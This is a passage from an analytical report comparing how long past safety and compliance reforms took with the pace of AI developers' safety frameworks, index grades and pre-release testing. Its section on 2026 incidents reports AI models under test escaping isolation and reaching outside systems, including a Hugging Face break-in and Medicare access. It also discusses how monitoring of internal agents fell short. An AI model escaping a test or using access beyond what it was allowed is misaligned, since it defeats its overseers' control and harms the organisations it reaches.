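A bank is fully compliant only if it gets the top score of 4 on every principle. Most banks scored 3 or 4, and a 3 means that only minor work remains. But progress had nearly stopped. *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) cites a calculation that the average score rose by only 0.03 points between 2019 and 2022. On the governance principle, the average fell slightly and one bank dropped to the lowest score. The Basel Committee thought that stricter inspections and the pandemic might have revealed weaknesses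 that earlier assessments had missed, in which case some banks' 2019 scores were too high.

The committee blamed old computer systems, underfunded programmes and too little attention from boards. Several banks had underestimated how much their projects depended on each other. Others widened their plans to cover new risks and more subsidiaries, which delayed completion. In January 2026 the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) still described compliance as "a continuous effort" and gave no new count.

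The deadline was also weakly enforced, and some countries never made the principles binding. In 2023 the committee was still encouraging supervisors to consider fines, higher capital requirements and limits on payments to shareholders for banks with long-standing problems. The European Central Bank has since made the subject a priority and threatened stronger action against banks that do not improve.

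American companies responded faster to section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the two duties the section created. Managers of every public company must assess its internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. The opinion is adverse if the auditor finds a material weakness, a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts.

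The duties took effect for larger companies with financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. In the first year, 598 of 3,801 companies (15.7%) reported a material weakness, according to Scarborough and Taylor, two accountants who examined the filings. In the second year, 402 of 3,907 did (10.3%). Only 154 companies reported one in both years, so about three-quarters of the first-year group no longer reported one in the second year, but 248 other companies did.

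The improvement continued for several years. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* reports that 3.4% of auditors' opinions were adverse in 2010. By 2015 the share had risen to 5.3%, probably because the board that oversees auditors had begun to check whether they had enough evidence for their opinions. The low figure for 2010 may therefore partly reflect lenient auditing.

Other research suggests that the official figures miss many weak companies. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness while the accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time. A fall in reporting could look like an improvement in controls. If the number of weak companies stayed the same but the share reporting a weakness fell from a half to a third, the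 reported rate would fall by a third, about as much as it fell between the first two years of section 404.

At least some of the improvement was probably real, however. Scarborough and Taylor cite figures from the research firm Glass Lewis showing that, between 2005 and 2006, the number of corrections to published accounts fell by 14% among companies that had to comply with section 404 and rose by 40% among those that did not yet have to. Corrections are harder to hide than weak controls, although the two groups differed in size and the comparison covers only one year.

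Smaller companies have made no comparable progress. They began reporting on their own controls in December 2007 and do not need an auditor's opinion on them. In 2015, 36.1% of the companies that filed only a management report judged their controls ineffective. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures* reports a rate of 37.3% among smaller companies for the 2025 financial year, compared with 3.8% among the largest. Over three-quarters of all unfavourable management reports that year came from companies that had reported ineffective controls the year before, and 83.6% mentioned too few or poorly trained accounting staff.

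The penalties have also been small. According to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2021), the US financial regulator fined four companies between $35,000 and $200,000 each in 2019 after their controls had failed for seven to ten years in a row. Hiring the accountants they lacked might have cost more.

### Reform after an accident

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the chief executives of the American electricity companies decided that they could deal with the problems better together. Within nine months they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread good practice.

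Some of INPO's work took much longer to set up. In an early account of the industry's response, published by the National Academies, a speaker describes a committee that was already asking whether the industry trained its operators well enough. But INPO didn't found its training academy until 1985, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a history by the industry's lobby group, NEI. The academy accredits each company's training for key plant jobs.

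INPO existed nine months after the accident, but the plants took much longer to improve by a common measure, the capacity factor. This is the electricity that plants generate as a share of what they would generate by running at full power all year. The average was about 65% in 1978, the last full year before the accident, and 56% in 1980, according to annual figures from the US Energy Information Administration. It did not pass the 1978 level until 1990, 11 years after the accident, and reached 88% in 2000.

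Capacity factors measure reliability, and safety only indirectly. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) treats the two as connected, which is plausible because a well-run plant has fewer breakdowns and emergency shutdowns. But safety work can also lower capacity factors, because a plant that closes for it generates nothing. After the accident, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission required changes to many plants, so the low figures of the early 1980s may partly reflect reform in progress.

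Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania are more direct evidence that better discipline was slow to reach every plant. In March 1987, more than seven years after INPO was founded, the commission ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO deserves only part of the credit for the later improvement, because the commission tightened its rules over the same period, competition in electricity markets gave owners a reason to run their plants harder, and closing some poor performers raised the average.

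The US Navy acted even faster after it lost the nuclear submarine Thresher on 10 April 1963, with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks quickly enough to surface. The Navy started a submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the loss. By December it had issued its requirements for certifying submarines.

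Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes from 1915 to 1963, an average of one every three years. In the 40 years since, it had lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. SUBSAFE may have made certified submarines safer almost at once, but after five years the programme had not reached every boat.

It is also hard to say when anyone could have known that SUBSAFE worked. If the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average, it would still go nine years without a loss about 5% of the time by chance. Good statistical evidence would therefore have taken until about 1972, even if the programme had worked perfectly from the start. If older and cruder submarines accounted for many of the earlier losses, it would have taken longer. An AI developer likewise cannot use the absence of a rare catastrophe to show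 that its governance works, so it has to measure something more frequent, such as how often its monitoring catches a planted attack.

The Navy later found that it had to keep checking compliance with SUBSAFE. In 1984 it reviewed whether staff were still following the programme as strictly as they had at first, and in 1985, 22 years after the first requirements, it created an independent office to strengthen compliance.

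### Building from nothing

Banks and electricity companies had to change existing organisations, but a country that wants its first nuclear power plant has to create a regulator, an operator, laws, training and emergency plans, and then build the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide for such countries, *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power*, divides the work into 19 areas and estimates that it takes about 10 to 15 years to go from first considering nuclear power to running a plant.

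Much of that time goes on construction, which an AI developer mostly avoids unless it needs the highest level of security. The United Arab Emirates' nuclear programme better shows how long the organisational work takes. The country published its nuclear policy in April 2008, created a regulator in 2009 and started building in 2012. Builders finished the first reactor in 2018, but the operator did not load the fuel until 2020 because it still needed a licence and its staff needed more time to prepare. The reactor began to supply electricity in August 2020, 12 years after the policy was published.

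For about two years, the Emirates had a finished reactor that its own organisation was not ready to run, even though the country had plenty of money and had hired experienced foreigners, including a former senior official of the American regulator to head its own. The reactor could safely stand idle because it had not yet been fuelled. An AI developer in the same position has a finished model that somebody could steal, and may also have a rival about to launch a similar one.

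### What the fast cases had in common

The table gives the time from each starting point until a rule or body existed, and then until a measured change in performance.

| Reform | Starting point | Time until a rule or body existed | Time until performance had measurably changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Loss of the Thresher, April 1963 | 2 months for the programme, 8 for its requirements | Nine years or more, because losses are rare |
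| INPO | Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | 9 months | 11 years for the capacity factor to pass its old level |
| Section 404, larger companies | Act of July 2002 | 27 months until the duties applied | About 40 months until reported weaknesses first fell |
| Section 404, smaller companies | Act of July 2002 | 65 months until the duties applied | No clear improvement by the 2025 financial year |
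| BCBS 239 | Publication in January 2013 | Immediately, with a deadline after 36 months | Two of 31 banks fully compliant after 113 months |
| First nuclear plant, United Arab Emirates | Policy of April 2008 | About 18 months for the regulator | 12 years to the first electricity |

The developer with nine months left has as much time as the electricity companies took to found INPO. In that time it could create a safety body and, judging by SUBSAFE, write strict requirements for it. Nothing in the table suggests that the developer could also show better performance by then.

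Both safety programmes that started within a year followed a recent accident. A disaster makes people accept burdens they would otherwise resist, but change can still be slow. BCBS 239 was a response to the financial crisis, yet the committee published it more than five years after the crisis began, and banks then had three more years to comply. By the deadline, many of the managers who remembered the crisis must have left.

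The Navy also had the advantage that one organisation owned the submarines, set the requirements and decided which boats could go to sea. BCBS 239 depended on supervisors in many countries, each of whom dealt with banks that operated in dozens of others. The nuclear industry was in between. INPO's board consists of electricity executives, and the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an advisory council, mainly of people from outside the industry, that reviews INPO's work. INPO inspects plants but cannot close them. The NRC, the government regulator, can, so a company that ignored INPO risked attracting the NRC's attention.

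The power to stop work probably matters a lot. The Navy limited how deep uncertified submarines could dive, which reduced the danger while it improved the fleet. An auditor cannot stop a company from trading, but an adverse opinion is public and may frighten investors. Banks that missed the BCBS 239 deadline often faced only mild consequences.

Scope also varied. SUBSAFE covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and lets it surface if water gets in, and leaves other dangers, such as fire, to other programmes. Section 404 covers only the accounts. BCBS 239 affects nearly every computer system in a bank that may have grown through decades of mergers. Section 404's narrower scope plausibly explains much of why big companies met it sooner than big banks met BCBS 239.

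Six cases are too few to tell which of these conditions matters most, especially since the successful programmes had several at once. But an AI developer can arrange most of them without waiting for an accident. Its chief executive can make one person responsible for whether a model is safe to release and give that person the power to block its release. The company can also begin with one danger, such as hacking, and certify each model against a short list of requirements for that danger. The list would have to be right, and the company would still have to deal with the other dangers.

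### How far the cases apply to AI developers

Getting the list right was easier for the Navy because engineers knew how seawater enters a submarine and could name every pipe, valve and weld whose failure would let it in. The list also stayed valid for years, because the ways steel fails don't change. An AI developer doesn't have a complete list of the ways its next model could be dangerous, so the times in the table, like those of the software firms, are probably too short for the parts of AI governance that depend on new research.

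AI developers have some advantages over these organisations. They are young and have few old systems to replace, so one of the main causes of delay at the banks hardly applies to them. Most are also much smaller than a global bank. A rule change that takes a bank years to introduce in all its subsidiaries might take an AI company with one office a few weeks.

Small size did not help companies under section 404, however. They had less to control, but they also had too few people to do the work. Each company also had to learn for itself. In the fourth year of section 404, when plenty of guidance and experience was available, 12.8% of auditors' opinions on companies reporting for the first time were adverse, only a little below the 15.7% for the first group, according to figures in Compliance Week. A new AI developer can read the leaders' safety policies, but its first release under a similar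 policy may still go badly.

AI developers should find it easier to pay for governance than small public companies did. The median company in GAO's sample paid $219,000 more in audit fees in the year it first needed an auditor's opinion on its controls. A frontier developer could easily afford that. But specialists in testing AI models are scarce, while public companies can hire from a large accounting profession that has trained people for more than a century.

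Competition makes AI governance harder than nuclear safety was in 1979. Most American electricity companies had local monopolies then, so they lost no customers by sharing what they had learned from their mistakes. They also knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers have the same worry, as several showed in their responses to the incidents of 2026. But they compete with each other for customers and engineers, and a detailed account of a failure may reveal how a model works.

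Even the nuclear industry may find INPO's methods hard to pass on to new companies. Every American electricity company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join. The start-ups' technology and finances differ from those of the older companies, and they have never been through an accident together. In these respects, AI developers are more like the start-ups than like INPO's founders.

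INPO and SUBSAFE are also well known because people regard them as successes. Many organisations reformed after a disaster with worse results, so a planner who looks only at the famous cases will underestimate how long reform takes. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, for example, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters and resumed flights within three years. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. The investigators found that the safety office had never had the independence and authority that the Challenger inquiry had called for, and that managers had again grown used to a known fault. The investigators recommended SUBSAFE as a model.

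After the Challenger disaster, NASA had a strong reason to change, a large budget, some of the best engineers in the world and a new safety body, but 17 years later it still had not fixed the problem. If the Columbia investigators were right, it lacked a safety organisation that could overrule the people responsible for the launch schedule.

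## What AI developers have built so far, and how fast

AI developers have much shorter records than NASA or the banks, because Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework only in September 2023. Their records are still the most direct evidence of how long the developer with nine months will need. Most companies that have a framework published it within months of having a frontier-level model. Some have taken more than two years to put theirs into practice, and several have since weakened their commitments.

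### From a strong model to a written framework

The table shows when nine developers first had a model about as capable as the best of its time, and when they first published a framework. Choosing that first model takes some judgment. For OpenAI, the table uses GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, when METR first proposed such frameworks. A negative delay means the framework came before the model, and a plus sign means the company still had no public framework in June 2026.

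| Developer | Founded | First model near the best | First framework | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | September 2023 | −6 |
| xAI | 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | August 2025 (draft in February) | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | May 2024 | 5 |
| Meta | 2004 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | February 2025 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | GPT-4, March 2023 | December 2023 | 9 |
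| Z.ai | 2019 | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | None | 11+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | Qwen3, April 2025 | None | 14+ |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | R1, January 2025 | None | 17+ |
| Mistral | 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | None | 28+ |

The median delay is nine months. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had signed general pledges on safety but had published no framework of their own. All four have already taken longer than nine months, so the median will stay the same however long they take.

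Choosing different models would change some rows. If Anthropic's first Claude, released in March 2023, counts as near the best, Anthropic's framework came six months late instead of six months early. OpenAI's delay would be more than three years if counted from GPT-3, which led the field in 2020, but nobody was asking for frameworks then.

A small company could probably write a first policy in about a month, so most of these delays must reflect priorities more than the amount of work. A public promise with a deadline helped only some companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. In the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute reminded Zhipu AI, now called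 Z.ai, of the framework it had promised in Seoul. A year later, the company still had no framework.

### From a written framework to a working one

In spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked the companies how much of their frameworks they had put into practice. Google DeepMind said all of its framework was working, two years after the first version. Anthropic said it had implemented most of its framework after about 32 months, and Meta said the same after about 15. OpenAI said it was still implementing its framework, about 29 months after the first version and a year after the current one.

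These answers are the nearest thing to a measurement of how long AI governance takes to build, and they make the 26 months in the plan for a smaller developer look reasonable. They should be read with some caution, because the companies judged their own work and all rewrote their frameworks while implementing them. Google DeepMind's answer covered what its policy requires for the risks it has detected, so a company that detects fewer risks has less to implement. OpenAI's answer is probably the most believable, because it is unflattering to the company.

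The frameworks are also vague about who can stop a release. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions, but the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, with a board committee overseeing them. Meta's chief AI officer approves releases. The index found no clearly named decision-maker in Google DeepMind's framework or xAI's. None of the five frameworks gives a safety specialist final authority, a weakness that NASA's safety office also had before the loss of Columbia.

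The index's reviewers found three gaps in testing at nearly every company:

- No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. These trials measure how much an AI model improves people's ability to cause harm.
- Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed.
- Companies paid too little attention to the risks of using a new model internally before release.

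A year earlier, the index had praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risk. A company can therefore run a demanding test on one model and skip it for a later one.

A developer can have governance measures in place without publishing a framework. Z.ai, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this within the past year. It also reported an emergency drill, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these claims.

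Other parts have arrived slowly even at the leading companies. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which tells employees how they can safely report concerns. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Anthropic had promised to publish its own soon, and by June 2026 it had, bringing the total to two of nine companies. The reviewers also thought that several companies, including OpenAI, had treated employees who spoke up worse than their policies suggested.

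### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. It has published four editions of its index since December 2024. For each edition, its staff collect evidence from company documents, safety benchmarks, research and news reports, and send the companies a survey. The 2026 survey had 35 questions, mostly about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing and internal use of new models.

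A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each category contains between four and ten indicators. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, and they grade only the categories they know about. The institute averages their grades within each category, then averages the six categories. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2 and a D 1, and a plus or minus changes the score by about a third of a point.

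Each category counts for a sixth of a company's overall score, so good disclosure can make up for weak plans. In July 2026 Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety.

The index depends mostly on what companies choose to publish, so it often can't distinguish bad practice from secrecy. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this and says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights because they so rarely disclose it. Planners therefore can't use the index to find out which developers have started work on the highest level of security, which has the longest lead time of anything a developer has to build.

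### The grades over four editions

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
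| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Anthropic's 2024 grade comes from the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. The other 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The December 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

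In July 2026 Anthropic received the highest grade of the nine companies, a C+, and no company earned an A in any category. Anthropic had received an A- in two categories a year earlier and in one category in December 2025.

The letter grades make some changes look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points, just enough to cross a grade boundary. Anthropic's score has barely moved in a year. The average score for the seven companies included in all of the last three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64, then fell to 1.47.

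The institute changed the test between editions, so any trend in these figures may partly reflect those changes. It used 33 indicators in July 2025, 35 in December 2025 and 37 in July 2026. Between July and December 2025, it dropped two measures of how well models resist attack and added a new set of safety benchmarks. The information sharing category grew from six indicators to ten, including one on companies' lobbying that moved from the governance category. The July 2026 edition added two indicators under current harms, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their models.

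The number of reviewers also changed, from six in July 2025 to eight in December and seven in July 2026, after two left and one joined. The results can be unstable. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 points and then fell by 0.55 within a year, although the company did not publish a framework at any time. A change of 0.1 or 0.2 points in one company's score is therefore weak evidence that its governance has changed.

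The new indicators can't explain xAI's fall, because it already had an F for current harms in December. Most of its loss came in governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D), where the indicators stayed the same. But xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began, and the survey mainly covers these two categories. Meta answered the survey in 2026 after declining in both 2025 editions, and its grades in the same two categories rose. Some of the changes in grades may therefore reflect which companies answered the survey.

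Other evidence also suggests that Meta and xAI moved in different directions. Meta published a new, much fuller framework in April 2026. xAI published its framework promptly, about six weeks after it released Grok 4, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, and nothing in the framework connects a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release.

The category for safety frameworks gives the fairest comparison over time, because it had the same four indicators in all three editions. Between July 2025 and July 2026 the grade rose at four of the five companies that have frameworks:

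| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |

The written frameworks have probably improved a little each year at the companies that take them seriously. Over the same period, the best models went from completing tasks that take a few hours to completing tasks that take about a working week.

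### What the companies object to

Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index does not suit how it develops models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. The French company publishes its models' weights, so customers can adapt a model and add the safety controls they need. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral added that it is also a risk for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on that risk.

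Part of this objection is fair. None of the 37 indicators gives a company credit for letting outsiders examine its weights. One indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. The three Chinese companies in the index also publish weights and were also in the bottom half.

Much of what Mistral lacks is unrelated to open weights. It could publish a framework, adopt a whistleblowing policy and answer a survey without changing how it distributes its models. Z.ai also publishes weights, and it answered the survey.

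Chinese companies have a different disadvantage. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in July 2025 that its index rewards voluntary self-governance and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese business, and that China already regulates advanced AI by law. Later editions gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. Both Chinese companies graded in July 2025 scored much higher in December but later lost much of that gain.

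The index also reflects a particular view of AI risk. Axios notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. This probably affects the existential safety grades most, because they depend heavily on how dangerous a reviewer expects future AI to be. Six of nine companies got an F in that category. It matters less when reviewers are judging whether a company has published a policy. If all the reviewers are equally harsh, the order of the companies should still be roughly right.

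### A second rating

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk, rated twelve developers in July 2025. A Future of Life Institute newsletter reported that SaferAI judged risk management at all twelve to be weak or very weak and ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

The two ratings agree on which companies lead and that standards are generally poor, but not on how the rest rank. Meta ranked third in SaferAI's rating but fifth in the index that month, behind Google DeepMind and xAI. SaferAI rates only risk management, while the index also covers matters such as privacy, whistleblowing and harm to users. A company that wants to know whether its release process works will learn more from SaferAI's rating.

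The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the ratings are not fully independent. The index takes its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the evidence in 2026, though the institute's own reviewers gave the grades. Both ratings also rely heavily on published documents, so if a company's documents misdescribe its practice, both ratings will be wrong in the same way.

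### How governance weakened

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to integrate safety more closely into their work. In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable AI.

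OpenAI's explanation has some merit, because safety specialists who work alongside the people building a model can notice problems earlier than a separate team would. But scattered specialists lack a separate team's budget and a manager who can complain when a launch takes the team's staff. The software maturity scale requires a permanent group at level 3 for much the same reason. OpenAI's release process remained after the closures, since other staff were responsible for it.

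In July 2025 the index recommended that OpenAI rebuild the safety capacity it had lost. By spring 2026 OpenAI's survey answers listed at least eight safety teams and projects, including work on dangerous-capability tests and control of AI agents. The survey also asked how many technical staff worked in such teams. OpenAI gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it has replaced what it dissolved. Of the companies that answered, only Z.ai gave a figure, of ten or more.

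Companies can also lower a requirement that they are not going to meet in time. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its definition of the security such a model needed to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. This closed a gap between the required security and what Anthropic had in place, without adding any protection.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Version 3 of its policy removed the original promise to pause if Anthropic could not make its models adequately safe. It also separated what Anthropic will do on its own from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of its competitors. If this comparison plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision.

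Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The argument is serious when rivals are only months behind, since the dangerous model would arrive soon anyway. It is weaker if the company that stops is well ahead, or if its example would persuade others to stop.

The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers have released. It may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it says publicly that it is making the adjustment, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

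If every company promises to hold back a model only if the others do, one company's refusal can free all of them from the promise. Suppose four developers make this promise, and each has an 80% chance of being willing to wait. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four wait is about 41%. With unconditional promises, a developer that waits at least delays its own model, whatever the others do.

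Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says on the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That overstates what the companies' policies allow, since they still require safeguards and, in Anthropic's case, extra approval. But he is right that the companies have retreated from earlier commitments.

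Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the first edition after it removed the pledge. Reviewers in that edition praised the new policy's detailed definitions and provisions for outside review, but one also said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. Because the grade is an average, it can rise even when a company withdraws its most demanding promise, so a planner should look at what each company will do when its safeguards are late, as well as its grade.

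Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed models in autumn 2026, even though they had already weakened their written promises to do so. Both showed more restraint than their policies required, but outsiders can't rely on restraint that a company has not promised.

### What the incidents of 2026 tested

The index covers evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before it became known that models under test had reached outside organisations. Those incidents happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies with the highest grades in the index. Companies with lower grades weren't necessarily safer, because the three leaders have the most capable models, run more tests, and may be more likely to notice and report what their models do.

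The reviewers rightly criticised companies for neglecting the risks that arise inside the company before a release. They advised OpenAI to assess those risks before giving many of its staff a new model. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after broad internal use had begun.

OpenAI also recognised the danger, writing in the same survey that once models become good enough at hacking, using them internally is a risk even if nobody misuses them. It already had a system that monitored all its standard internal coding agents and alerted staff to suspicious actions, and it said it was speeding up its work on tests, safeguards and operating procedures because of the risk. A few weeks later, before that work was finished, its models got out of a test.

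In its account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI blames reliance on isolation alone, and its decision to extend monitoring to all internal use suggests that the earlier monitoring was too narrow. Companies may easily make this mistake, because a safety test feels like a precaution and staff may not treat it as dangerous in itself. A developer building its first capability tests should therefore have monitoring and an incident plan working before it tests a strong model. In the plan for the developer with nine months, incident response is ready in month 10, three months before the tests.

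A case that affected Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how slowly an organisation can react even after a model has reached an outside system. The access took place in June 2026 and was discovered in August, one to three months later. The Australian government was notified in September. A developer could therefore lose much of the six months that OpenAI had between two tiers of its framework before it knew that something had gone wrong.

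Slow detection and slow notification need different remedies. To find an incident sooner, a company needs complete records of what its agents do and people or software to search them. Even Anthropic does not expect to finish its central records until January 2027. To tell a government sooner, a company mainly needs to decide in advance who will contact the government and when, which costs almost nothing.

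Many companies had not settled when to notify outside authorities of a serious problem. In spring 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside authority if tests showed that a model exceeded its own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it aims to share relevant information with governments in that case, and Z.ai said its policy requires it to tell a regulator promptly. The institute's question was about test results, but a company with no rule for reporting those may well have to improvise after a break-in.

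## Readiness of evaluators, regulators and organisations that use AI

A developer's governance depends partly on people it does not employ. If it suffers a break-in, whoever it has arranged to call must be competent to help. The 26-month plan ends with an outside review, which a small company may struggle to arrange if the few qualified reviewers are busy with a launch at OpenAI. Regulators may hold the developer to technical standards that are still being written. The banks and hospitals that buy its model have to notice when the model misbehaves. All of these organisations need time to prepare, and the developer can do little to hurry them.

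### Staff and money at the evaluators

METR has far more money than it had two years ago, but its staff has grown much less. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR's tax filing, reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, confirms the 2024 figure and shows that METR spent $8.2 million that year. Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so METR's yearly budget may not have grown fivefold.

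METR had 20 employees in early 2024 (TIME, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) and about 30 by April 2026 (The Indian Express, *How do you measure an AI boom?*). It still had fewer than 50 in October. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said it was short of talent rather than money, although it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). At that salary, $71 million would pay 50 people for almost three years.

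Vals AI, a company that sells tests of AI models, has hired faster. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026. In his August announcement, *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) wrote that the team had tripled in six months and that investors had put in $40 million. The two accounts are consistent, since tripling a staff of eight gives 24 by August. But Vals mostly measures how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, which businesses have a clear reason to pay for. It announced a new hacking benchmark and an index of self-improving AI only in August, so its growth overstates how much testing for danger has grown.

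The whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom.

### Days with the model

Evaluators often need at least 20 business days to test a substantially new system, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several of them have adopted. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the same minimum for most evaluation methods. Evaluators rarely get that long before a release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

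Most of the other figures in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) and CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) are the two governments' testing bodies.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
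| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
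| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
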